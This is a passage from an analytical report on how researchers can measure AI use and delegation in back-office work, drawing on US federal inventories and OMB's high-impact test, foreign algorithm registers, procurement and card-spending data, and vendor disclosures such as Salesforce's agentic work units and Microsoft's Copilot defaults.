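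Both conditions must hold, so the lack of a high-impact label is not evidence that people make the decisions. An AI that chose the hospital group's glove supplier on its own might not get the label, because losing a routine contract does not clearly affect any of the listed interests. An AI that draws up the staff roster is more likely to qualify. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it determines conditions of federal employment or reassigns workers to new tasks or teams, unless the agency documents why the use does not meet the definition.

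Critics object mainly to the first condition. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argued that it also makes little technical sense. High-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it can be very hard to tell whether the AI or the person supplied the main reason. Friedler thinks the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. It would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision process at all.

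Agencies have applied the test inconsistently. Brookings reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked uses as high-impact even though the output was not the sole basis for acting. Two offices in the Justice Department gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Across the government, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not.

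The test's effect on the totals is less clear. High-impact uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024, counting the equivalent categories, to 12.3% in 2025, but their number rose from 351 to 445. Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) became high-impact and 32 lost the designation. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Biden administration's definition of rights-impacting AI already referred to a principal basis, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so some of the downgrades may reflect a different reading of a similar test.

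The administration defends the test partly by pointing to the burden of safeguards. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the OMB memorandum behind the current rules, argues that safeguards should be proportionate to risk and that unnecessary requirements keep agencies from adopting useful AI. If every AI that played any part in a decision required the full set of safeguards, an agency might have to assess a tool that only finds the right page in a file. Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would put that tool in the same category as one that recommends whom to reject.

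Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, argues in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's judgement then justifies the decision. The memorandum calls this test "functional, not formal", so a signature alone is not enough. It tells agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record, or merely restate its reasons.

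On this reading, the test resembles the distinction between formal and real authority, and it is a better question about control than any in the business surveys. Friedler's objection still applies, because someone has to find out what officials actually do. Kupor asks agencies to judge from the documented record, but a busy official can record a ten-second check as an independent review. The record would also look good if a buyer opened only the top three files in an AI's ranking. Kupor does ask for particular attention to decisions that remove an applicant from consideration, which would help if agencies sampled the rejected files.

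Agencies also have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, since it brings extra work. The safeguards became compulsory in April 2026, and FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, in some cases removing the label. These agencies may have been correcting mistakes after a proper review, but the public can't easily tell because agencies published so little about the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information, and AI Analytics counted only 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process. For most of the others, agencies left the question blank, so an appeal may still be possible.

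### Why a longer list does not mean more AI

NASA reported 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. It had begun to include research and development uses it previously left out, after changes in the reporting requirements and comments on its 2024 list. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use explained the increase. The extra entries made science the most common topic in the federal inventory. The Department of Energy's total has also gone up and down, in at least one year because officials changed their view of which research counts.

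News outlets also published different growth rates for the number of AI use cases listed from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive reported a rise of 105%, and Brookings reported 69%. Both used the correct 2025 total of 3,611 but compared it with different versions of the 2024 list. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after the deadline, and did not yet include the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation. OMB then added late submissions, which raised the 2024 total to 2,133, according to FedScoop.

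The 69% is the better figure, because the 105% treats every Justice Department entry as new. Leaving NASA out of both years lowers the growth further, to 51% (from 2,115 entries to 3,186). Even the 51% does not measure how much AI use grew, because the entries include planned and retired systems and other agencies may also have become more thorough. GAO, Congress's auditor, had earlier recommended that 15 agencies complete or correct their inventories, so better compliance alone should have produced some growth.

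Officials also differ about which systems to list. According to Brookings, some agencies listed general statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times, while others left them out. Researchers could measure the trend more reliably by tracking the same systems from year to year and counting how many move from trial to operation and how many are retired. OMB's form includes an identification number that would allow this, but several agencies, including GSA, did not publish it in 2025. Matching systems by name fails whenever an agency renames one. And if the government replaced ten small tools with one large one, the list would shorten even if AI were doing more of the work.

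### Registers outside the United States

Some other governments ask more directly how work is divided between people and AI. The Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS* (2025) has a yes-or-no column for whether a system is autonomous and a second column that describes which decisions the AI makes and where human oversight occurs. Adding these two columns to the US form would make it much easier to distinguish delegation from use. But Ontario's data file was only 2.1 KiB in June 2026, so it can describe very few systems.

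Public bodies give still more detail under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, describing how a tool fits into a decision, how often they use it, what people review and how someone affected can appeal. Frequency of use is especially valuable because it lets researchers give more weight to a tool that handles a million cases than to one that handles 50. But the duty mainly covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so an AI that matches a department's invoices would normally need no record.

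The Dutch government's algorithm register, opened in December 2022, covers simpler algorithms as well as AI, so a rule-based program can qualify. This wider scope avoids some arguments about what counts as AI, such as whether a constraint solver does, but it also means that the number of Dutch entries is not comparable with the American total. Public bodies had no general legal duty to take part when the register opened, so its growth partly reflects how many have joined. Its entries also describe human intervention.

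The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems that covers private suppliers as well as governments. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing suppliers, managing stock or checking invoices. It also omits most logistics, although it includes safety components used in managing road traffic. Some staff scheduling qualifies, because the Act covers AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. The Taiwanese hospital's system, which forecasts how much work each nurse can bear, would probably qualify if a European hospital used it for rosters. The Israeli solver probably would not qualify if it only applied general limits on night duty.

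The Act also exempts some listed uses that do not materially influence a decision, which is likely to cause disputes like those over the principal basis test. Suppliers of high-risk systems must register them, but institutions that use the systems have to register only if they are public authorities. A private hospital group could therefore let AI set its rosters without appearing in the database, even if the supplier did.

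The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. If they start that late, the database would contain little about staff scheduling before 2028 and would still omit nearly all purchasing.

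## Procurement and spending records

Procurement and spending records may reveal AI systems that a register omits, because paying a supplier leaves a record even when no law or policy requires officials to register the system. Some of these records also cover private firms, which seldom have to register anything. But researchers first have to work out which of millions of purchases involve AI, and even then they know only what the buyer paid for.

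### What a contract record contains

A public contract record typically lists the buyer, the supplier, the contract's value, its start and end dates, a short description and a category code. Suppose the hospital group buys software that uses AI to forecast demand and order gloves. The record might show £300,000 over three years, paid to a software reseller for a "stock management system", with the code for business software. This would be accurate, but it would give a researcher no reason to suspect that the software uses AI.

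Category codes classify purchases by the type of good or service, such as software, consultancy or medical equipment, and AI can be part of any of these. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its analysis of US contracts that important technologies often cut across the codes, so finding the relevant contracts takes expert judgement. A search for contracts coded as software would return mostly ordinary software and miss an X-ray machine that comes with AI.

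A contract's recorded value usually covers its whole term, so a ten-year agreement can add its full amount to the year the buyer signs it.

### Searching by keyword or by supplier

The simplest way to identify AI contracts is to search their titles and descriptions for words such as "machine learning". CSET found 806 US federal contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning, in data curated by the analytics company Govini. The government had spent about $536 million on them since 2005, more than half of it in 2022. The data run only into 2023. CSET considers the total too low because the search misses broader analytical services that include AI, and any contract whose description doesn't mention it. Some of the growth may reflect a change in vocabulary, since a company that sold "predictive analytics" in 2012 had good reason to call the same product AI ten years later.

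Tussell, a British company that sells data on public contracts, uses a similar method in the United Kingdom. It searches the titles and descriptions of awarded contracts for AI capabilities, products and companies (Piggott, 2025, *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*). *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) reports that Tussell's tracker had found 1,309 contracts, worth £3.45 billion, from January 2018 to July 2025.

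A single contract makes up 30% of that value. In 2021 the Met Office, Britain's weather service, agreed to pay Microsoft £1.03 billion over ten years for a supercomputer. AI is meant to improve the forecasts over time, but most of the money presumably pays for conventional computing. The Met Office machine and the University of Bristol's £176 million supercomputer for AI research together account for 35% of the total. Among the contracts Horton lists, the closest to back-office work is with the software company UiPath, which automates front-office and back-office tasks for the Department for Work and Pensions. It is worth nearly £10 million over three years, or about 0.3% of the total.

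Keyword searches also pick up contracts that barely involve AI. In June and July 2025, the tracker added 35 contracts worth £88 million. One was a £35 million contract between National Highways and the consultancy Deloitte for a "Chief Data Office". Its description mentions AI as an example of a capability the office might develop. A researcher could reasonably include this contract or leave it out, but leaving it out lowers the two-month total by 40%.

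The number of contracts is less sensitive to such cases than their value. Piggott reports that the number rose from 32 in 2018 to 306 in 2024. In 2024 alone it rose by 43%, while the total value fell. Piggott attributes the fall to AI becoming cheaper. That may be right, but one or two large contracts can also determine whether a year's total rises or falls. The count has problems too. It grew by 178 between the February and July 2025 editions, but June and July contributed only 35 of these. Late entries or a wider set of keywords may explain part of the rest, since Piggott had warned that Tussell might change its approach.

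Tussell puts AI at roughly 2.5% of the value of public contracts for IT services and software, and concludes that the excitement about AI "hasn't filtered into public procurement in a meaningful way". That conclusion is fair for contracts that mention AI, but much less certain for the other 97.5%, which could include many accounting and purchasing systems with AI features.

Researchers can start from a list of companies that sell AI instead of searching for keywords. This works best for companies that specialize in AI. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and monitoring machine-learning models, so nearly all of them probably involved AI even if their descriptions didn't mention it. All 54 came from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Defense had twice as many, but Homeland Security's disclosed spending was seven times as high, perhaps partly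 because Defense more often left out the amount. These missing amounts make it risky to rank agencies by spending.

The method works badly for large technology companies. CSET also counted 827 contracts that mention Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure includes machine-learning tools, but customers use it for storage and ordinary computing too, so many of the 827 may have nothing to do with AI. Searching for Microsoft as the supplier would not solve this, because other contractors can also provide Azure. Searching only for AI specialists would miss many AI contracts. Joe Hill, of the British think tank Re:State, says in Horton's article that many of the AI contracts in Tussell's data went to large digital companies and systems integrators, which combine other companies' products, rather than to AI specialists. If the hospital group buys its ordering system through an integrator, the AI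 company's name may not appear in the record.

### The World Bank's classification of six million contracts

A language model can read each contract's description and judge whether the contract involves AI, even if the description contains no obvious keyword. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) relies on this kind of classification, applied to 6,127,564 contracts from the European Union's tender database, the Open Contracting Partnership and the World Bank itself. The published dataset, the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), contains the 17,865 contracts, about 0.3% of the total, that were classified as AI and could be matched to a country income group.

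The report divides the contracts into "front end" uses, which deliver services to citizens, and "back end" uses, which support administration. It concludes that 88.7% of governments' AI systems serve internal functions, that 78.5% use predictive or optimisation models, and that only 7.6% use generative AI, mostly at the front end. The 88.7% figure matches the sample sizes in the report's charts, which cover 13,986 back-end contracts and 1,774 front-end ones. The charts omit the other 2,105 contracts in the published set.

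The World Bank's "back end" category is much broader than back-office work, so the 88.7% is not the share of government AI that does back-office work. The category includes weather forecasting, satellite monitoring of forests and the selection of taxpayers for audit. The ten named task categories cover predictive analytics, document processing, satellite imagery, environmental warnings, farming, energy, transport, cybersecurity, robotics and surveillance.

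None of the ten categories is specific to purchasing, invoicing, payroll or staff scheduling. A tool that forecasts demand for gloves would probably come under predictive analytics, and one that reads invoices under document processing, but both categories also cover many other uses. Most of the categories also appear at the front end, so the division between front end and back end depends on how the model classified a short description. The sample is also uneven, because high-income countries account for 80% of the contracts in the two charts. The 88.7% is a share of contracts, so it does not show how many systems came into use or how much work they do.

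The World Bank's documents are inconsistent about which model classified the contracts. The report and the dataset page name GPT-5, but *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek and Gemini identified the AI contracts. It also warns that repeating the classification may not give exactly the same result. GPT-5 may have only sorted the contracts into categories, but the dataset page credits it with identifying them as well. The chapter that presents the results does not compare the models' classifications with ones made by hand. Agreement between several models would be a fairly weak check, because language models often make the same mistakes.

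### False positives when AI contracts are rare

The lack of an accuracy check matters because so few contracts involve AI. Suppose that 3,000 contracts in a million do, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.3% of the other 997,000. That adds 2,991 false positives, so about half of the contracts it flags don't involve AI, even though it classifies 99.7% of all contracts correctly.

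In general, if a share *π* of contracts involve AI, and the classifier flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flagged contracts that involve AI is *πs*/(*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the same million contracts, still assuming that the classifier flags every contract that involves AI (*s* = 1).

| False-positive rate | False AI contracts | Genuine share of flagged contracts |
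|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 299 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 75% |
| 0.3% | 2,991 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,970 | 23% |

Across the World Bank's six million contracts, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would wrongly label about 18,300 contracts as AI, slightly more than the whole published set, so the actual rate was probably lower. For nine in ten of the published contracts to be genuine, the rate would have to be below 0.03%, or about three errors in every 10,000 contracts. That would be hard to achieve, because even people could disagree about how to classify a case like Deloitte's Chief Data Office.

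False positives also distort trends. If a classifier wrongly flags about 3,000 contracts every year while the number of genuine ones doubles from 3,000 to 6,000, the flagged total rises from 6,000 to 9,000, so growth of 100% looks like 50%.

Researchers could read 400 randomly chosen contracts from the flagged set to estimate, within about five percentage points, what share really involve AI. They could also reduce the share of false positives by running the classifier only on IT contracts. If 3% of those involve AI, the same false-positive rate of 0.3% would mean that 91% of flagged contracts involve AI, but this approach would miss any AI bought as consultancy or medical equipment.

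Misses are harder to check. If the classifier missed as many AI contracts as it found, only about three in every 1,000 unflagged contracts would involve AI, so people would have to read thousands to find a few dozen. It would be more efficient to find the contracts for AI systems that agencies bought from vendors and listed in their use case inventories, then count how many the classifier flagged. Even this would miss systems that neither the agency nor the contract describes as AI.

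### Card and invoice data from private firms

Private firms don't usually publish their contracts, but the companies that process their payments can see what those firms buy. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly AI index based on its customers' card payments, invoices and bank transfers. It identifies AI purchases from merchant names and invoice line items. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses in the index paid for AI in October 2026.

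*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that any payment for AI during the month counts as adoption. A firm where one employee has a $20 chatbot subscription therefore counts the same as one that runs its purchasing on AI.

The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but they may not be representative because they all chose to become Ramp customers. Firms that adopt a new payment platform are probably also quicker to buy other new software. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 50.4% for March 2026, alongside a US government estimate of 18.9%. Weighting the data by industry and size could narrow the gap, but it would not correct for differences between Ramp's customers and other firms of the same size in the same industry.

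The index also undercounts some uses because, as the St. Louis Fed notes, it excludes free tools and AI features inside other software. For December 2025, only 4.3% of businesses appeared as paying customers of Google's AI, but Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* acknowledges that this probably misses firms that get Google's Gemini model with their office software. If the hospital group's purchasing system included AI, the group's payments for it would look like any other payments to a software company.

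How much firms spend is more informative than whether they spend anything. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and these are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Total spending therefore mostly reflects a few hundred unusual firms and is little evidence of how a typical hospital or wholesaler works.

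Ramp has also begun to divide AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. All other departments, including purchasing, finance and executive leadership, accounted for the remaining 14.7%. This is reasonable evidence that the back-office departments of Ramp's customers were not yet large direct buyers of AI. It is weaker evidence about how much back-office work AI does, because an engineering team might build an ordering agent for the purchasing department and pay its running costs.

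### Whether weekend use reveals delegation

Ramp's data may also help show how far businesses delegate work to AI. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) argue that if agents worked around the clock without people, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity. They measure use in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI providers charge. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

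The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a good deal of delegation to AI agents. An agent that checks invoices without human involvement still has to wait for them to arrive, and most suppliers send them on weekdays. Purchase orders and delivery bookings also follow the working week. Engineering teams account for most of the spending, so their working habits may hide a different pattern in the back office.

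The Sunday share of AI use probably also depends on things other than autonomy, such as engineers working at weekends or changes in which firms the data cover. Suppose that 6.5% of supervised use falls on Sundays, as with card transactions, and that autonomous use is spread evenly over the week, with 14.3% on Sundays. The Sunday share of 9.8% in late 2025 would then mean that about 42% of use was autonomous, and the 6.3% share the following summer would mean that almost none was. So large a fall is hard to believe. A better test would compare the hour each invoice arrives with the hour the AI processes it. If the AI processes invoices within minutes at three in the morning, a person is probably not starting each task.

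### Why spending is a poor guide to control

Falling prices make spending an unreliable measure even of how much AI a firm uses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 41% in 2026, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. A firm with an unchanged budget could therefore buy 69% more tokens, and one that cut its budget by a quarter could still buy more than before.

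The link between spending and control is weaker still. Suppose the hospital group's agent processes 500,000 tokens for each of its 400 glove orders a year, as it reads stock records, compares prices and writes the order. At $0.68 per million tokens, this costs $136 a year. If nobody reviews the orders, the agent controls every glove purchase for that amount. By contrast, the Met Office's £1.03 billion supercomputer produces forecasts and makes no purchases.

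Some AI systems may involve no purchase from an AI company. According to the World Bank, Kenya's judiciary worked with researchers on an algorithm that suggests a mediator for each court case sent to mediation. The system handles more than 10,000 cases a year and over 1,500 mediators. Finding a mediator used to take up to ten days, but most cases now have one within a day. A search of AI contracts could easily miss the algorithm, although it plays an important part in scheduling the courts' work. The algorithm does not control the assignments, because court officers make all the final decisions, but a payment record would not show this either.

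An institution can also grow more dependent on AI while spending little on it. The World Bank warns that AI becomes more expensive to leave as it absorbs an organisation's data and is built into its workflows, and that providers encourage this through free pilots and bundled features. A free pilot adds nothing to recorded spending, but the hospital group's planners might stop forecasting by hand while it lasts. If a vendor adds AI to existing software when the contract is renewed, the records may show the same supplier and description at a slightly higher price, with no separate contract for the AI.

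Contract records are more useful for finding shared suppliers. They name the supplier and the dates, so researchers can count how many public hospitals buy purchasing software from the same company and see when those contracts end, whether or not the software includes AI. Where buyers also publish the specification, researchers could read a sample to learn whether the buyer required a person to approve each order or required a way to keep ordering during an outage. These requirements would be better evidence about control and dependence than the price, although staff may have since stopped following them.

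## Vendor disclosures and AI built into business software

A contract record can show which vendor sold the hospital group its purchasing software, but the vendor may add AI to the software years after the group signed. The vendor then knows more about the AI than anyone else, including which customers have a feature switched on and how often it runs. Vendors publish some of this information, mostly to attract customers and investors, and their figures for AI customers, agents and actions measure very different things.

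### How AI arrives in an update

Suppose the hospital group has used the same purchasing system for six years, and the vendor updates it every few months. One spring, an update adds an assistant that suggests order quantities and compares suppliers. The group signs nothing and pays nothing extra. The assistant can read stock levels, prices and past orders from the first day because the system already holds them.

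The size of the change depends on what "on by default" means. Buyers may have to look for the assistant, in which case many will never open it. It may fill in a suggested quantity where buyers used to enter their own, which could affect most orders within a week. Or it may start placing small orders on its own after the update, even though nobody at the group decided to delegate that task.

An added AI feature also tends to inherit the access rights the institution has already set. On 2 December 2026, Salesforce, whose software keeps companies' records of their customers and sales, announced a plug-in that connects those records to ChatGPT. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Salesforce executive Desiree Motamedi as saying that customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls "carry through".

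This is a useful safeguard, since a buyer who cannot open the payroll files cannot have the AI read them either. But institutions usually set permissions with people in mind. Suppose a buyer at the hospital group may approve orders of up to £5,000 and has time to approve 20 a day, worth £100,000 at most. An agent working under the same login could approve 2,000 a day, worth up to £10 million, without breaking the rule. The group would also need a daily limit, which it did not need while a person did the work.

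### Anthropic's models in Microsoft Copilot

In September 2025, Microsoft let customers use Anthropic's Claude models in parts of Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Customers had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own commercial terms, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* (2025). The notice, dated 8 December 2025, announced that Microsoft would turn the models on by default for many customers on 7 January 2026, giving administrators 30 days to opt out. Microsoft rated the impact on administrators and users as high.

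Customers no longer needed an agreement with Anthropic, because Anthropic had become a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract. Microsoft turned Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. It did not offer the models in its government clouds. The default probably differs by region because of where the data go. Microsoft excluded the models from its commitment to process European customers' data in Europe. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, explains that the data travel from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States.

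Only a global administrator, who has the widest rights over an organisation's Microsoft account, could change the setting. Turning the models off could remove some features. In a hospital group, the administrator would normally work in IT, so the head of supplies might never learn that buyers could now give a spreadsheet of glove bids to a different company's model.

For many users, however, the change only made Claude available. Users of Excel's agent mode and of Researcher, Copilot's tool for longer enquiries, still had to select "Try Claude", as the University of Miami told its staff and students. Anyone building an agent in Copilot Studio also had to choose the model. A researcher who counted every affected customer as a user of Anthropic's models would therefore be measuring availability rather than use. Microsoft can presumably see how many customers switched the models off and how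 many people tried them, but its notice gives neither number.

Microsoft later changed the defaults again by creating a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer of 2026. Microsoft says this setting is on by default even in the EU and the UK for organisations whose Microsoft account dates from after 25 March 2026, and that changing it does not alter the general setting. A new British clinic that checked only the general setting could therefore be wrong about whether Anthropic's models are turned on in Excel.

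In July 2026 Microsoft did something similar with models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. The first version of the notice described the new setting as "initially Disabled by default" (Microsoft, 2026), but the setting would turn on automatically if an administrator did nothing before 24 July. *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) dates from about 9 July, so administrators had about two weeks to object.

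Changes like these can also expose institutions that never signed anything with Anthropic to interruptions like the one in June 2026.

### What each kind of document can reveal

Release notes and administrator notices are the best public record of what a feature does, when it arrived and whether customers had to ask for it. A researcher could use five years of notices for a purchasing system to date each step from suggesting order quantities to placing orders automatically. But these records rarely show how many customers kept a feature on.

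Lists of subprocessors can reveal which AI company is behind a product. European data protection law requires vendors to inform customers before adding a subprocessor, so many vendors publish dated lists. However, the lists name companies that process customer data, which may not include the company that developed the model. Copilot has long used OpenAI's models, by default on computers that Microsoft operates. According to *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026), OpenAI became a subprocessor for some Copilot services only in June 2026, when its own computers could start handling requests. Using the list to date Copilot's reliance on OpenAI would therefore give a date years too late.

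Customer case studies are one of the few types of vendor document with evidence about delegation, because they often describe the process, including what the AI may agree to or order without approval. However, vendors choose satisfied customers, so ten case studies of automatic ordering show that it is possible but don't show that it is common.

Most of the numbers that vendors disclose appear in annual reports and earnings statements. Companies are legally answerable to investors for these figures, which discourages fabrication. But investors want to know about growth, and a total for all products is enough to show it, so the figures seldom separate back-office work such as invoice matching from customer-service chatbots.

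### What Salesforce and Workday count

Salesforce publishes an unusual number of AI figures, but most of its software is for sales and customer service, not the back office. Workday is more relevant because institutions use its software for personnel, payroll and finance. The figures below come from CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026) and Quartr's *Workday (WDAY) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which despite its title covers the period to October 2025. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and Slackbot is the assistant in its messaging program, Slack.

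| Published figure | What it counts | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce: over 18,500 Agentforce deals by late 2025 | Agreements since launch, paid or not | A licence or trial agreed |
| Salesforce: over 9,500 paid Agentforce deals by late 2025 | Agreements with a price | A licence sold |
| Salesforce: about $1.2 billion in Agentforce recurring revenue, early 2026 | Yearly value of subscriptions | Licences sold |
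| Salesforce: over 2 million monthly Slackbot users, autumn 2026 | People who used it during a month | A feature used |
| Salesforce: 7.2 billion Agentic Work Units, August to October 2026 | Tasks by AI agents and features | Steps run |
| Workday: over 75% of core customers use AI products, late 2025 | Customers with some use | A feature used |
| Workday: over 1 billion AI actions, February to October 2025 | Actions by AI features | Steps run |

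Only about half of the 18,500 Agentforce deals were paid, so a reader who took that total as the number of paying customers would have overestimated it by nearly a factor of two. Salesforce also tracks accounts "in production" (in regular operation), which is a better sign of use. CRN Asia reports that these grew by 70% in a quarter, but the growth rate alone doesn't show what share of the paid deals they made up.

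Revenue can rise before use does, for the same reason. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, from August 2026, cites the $1.2 billion alongside a report in which customers doubted that their data and organisations were ready for agents. Both can be true because a customer starts paying when it signs and may take a year to start using an agent.

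The work unit looks closest to a measure of delegation. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines it as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", but its examples are a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked, which are steps in a task. An agent ordering gloves might receive the request, reason about it, read the stock record, look up three prices, write the order and email the supplier. If each step counts, one order makes eight units, and the hospital group's 400 orders a year make 3,200. A buyer who asked an assistant 3,200 questions and placed every order personally would produce at least as many units.

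Futurum Group, a technology analyst firm, likewise points out that the unit measures completed tasks, not business outcomes. The unit also gives little information about where AI is used. According to Salesforce, AI agents for customer service accounted for 232 million of the 1.6 billion units in the quarter to April 2026, or about 15%. Much of the rest came from agents for employees and from Slack, where a unit could be anything from summarizing a conversation to changing a customer's record.

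Salesforce has also changed how it defines the agentic work unit. When it introduced the unit in February 2026, it had counted 2.4 billion to date, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports 7.2 billion for the latest quarter, compared with 4 billion under a restated measure. The 80% growth on the restated basis is probably sound. Comparing 7.2 billion with the 1.6 billion for the spring would give growth of 350%, but would mix two measures.

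In the same results, Salesforce did not report Agentforce revenue separately, though it had in each of the previous four quarters. Faisal notes that the figure had been rising, and cites the news site Semafor's comment that companies tend to drop a number when it no longer supports their story. A less suspicious explanation is that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in ordinary licences, which makes any split between AI and other revenue somewhat arbitrary. If a customer renews a £100,000 licence that includes AI, the vendor could attribute £5,000 or £40,000 of it to AI.

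Labels have been just as unstable. Salesforce (2026) says it merged its products into two revenue categories for its 2027 financial year, one of them called "Agentforce Apps", because agents were "deeply embedded across every application". That category presumably includes subscriptions from customers who never run an agent. *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company removed "Agentforce" from the names of its leading products, so its main sales program became Sales Cloud again. Anyone tracking AI by searching contracts for "Agentforce" would have seen a fall that autumn even if the software had not changed.

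Some AI activity comes from outside the vendor's own products. Millward (2026) reports in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* that agents' calls into Salesforce's applications through two technical channels rose sixfold. A vendor of purchasing software could report a similar rise without having any AI features of its own, if its customers' agents, built on other companies' models, logged in and placed orders.

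Workday's 75% is high, but a customer that uses AI only for job advertisements could count towards it. Its billion actions have the same problem as Salesforce's units, and the two totals are not comparable because each company decides what counts as an action.

### Why vendors exaggerate to some and play down to others

Vendors have a reason to exaggerate their AI to investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, brought its first cases over such exaggeration in March 2024, against two investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, had falsely claimed to use AI on its clients' data to choose investments.

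In a later case, Presto Automation claimed that its voice system for restaurant drive-throughs removed the need for people to take orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto had also failed to disclose that the technology in its early installations belonged to another company. The product was not back-office software, but the same claim would be easier to make about processing invoices, because a supplier can't tell whether a person or a program approved its payment, while a drive-through customer may notice a human voice.

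Vendors can also have an incentive to understate their AI to regulators and cautious customers. A vendor whose software ranks suppliers or proposes shifts may prefer to call it decision support, since rules such as the EU's AI Act impose fewer duties on systems that do not materially influence a decision. A hospital's lawyers may also accept an "assistant" more readily than an "autonomous agent". It is hard to know how often vendors do this, because investors seldom sue over understatements.

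Researchers could look for both by comparing what a vendor tells investors about a feature with the feature's manual. Where they differ, the manual is probably the better evidence, because administrators need it to learn which actions require approval, and customers would soon complain if it were wrong.

### The claim that 89% of AI use is invisible

Staff can also use AI that neither their employer nor its software vendors provided, such as a chatbot opened in a browser. Security vendors and writers often repeat the claim that about 89% of enterprise AI use is invisible to IT departments. The figure comes from a 2025 report by LayerX, which sells software for monitoring and securing employees' browsers.

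LayerX measured connections to generative AI tools in its customers' browsers. About 71% came through personal accounts. Of the connections through company accounts, 58% bypassed single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login for many programs and records when they do. Together, these two groups make up roughly 88% of all connections (71% plus 58% of the remaining 29%), close to the headline figure.

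"Invisible" means the firm's login system had no record of the connection, though its IT department might still see it in network traffic. The percentage is a share of connections, not work, so a clerk who opens a chatbot ten times to reword emails counts ten times as much as one who uses it once to choose a supplier. LayerX's customers are not a random sample of firms, and LayerX profits if the problem looks large. The number is therefore best read as marketing, though the practice it describes is real.

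For the back office, the larger difficulty is that browser monitoring misses AI that works through APIs or inside approved software. If the hospital group's ordering agent makes 50,000 API calls a year, none of them is a browser login. When AI inside the purchasing system suggests a quantity, the IT department can see that the buyer logged in to approved software through an approved account, but not that AI was involved.

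### A disclosure that would help

A more useful disclosure would cover one function at a time, such as forecasting, supplier ranking, ordering, invoice matching or shift planning. For each, the vendor would state how many customers have the AI feature active and what it may do without approval. A fictional vendor of purchasing software with 2,000 customers might publish this for automatic ordering:

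| Status of the ordering feature | Customers |
|---|---|
| Included in the licence | 2,000 |
| Switched on | 1,400 |
| Switched on by the vendor's default and never changed | 1,150 |
| Used for at least one order in the past month | 900 |
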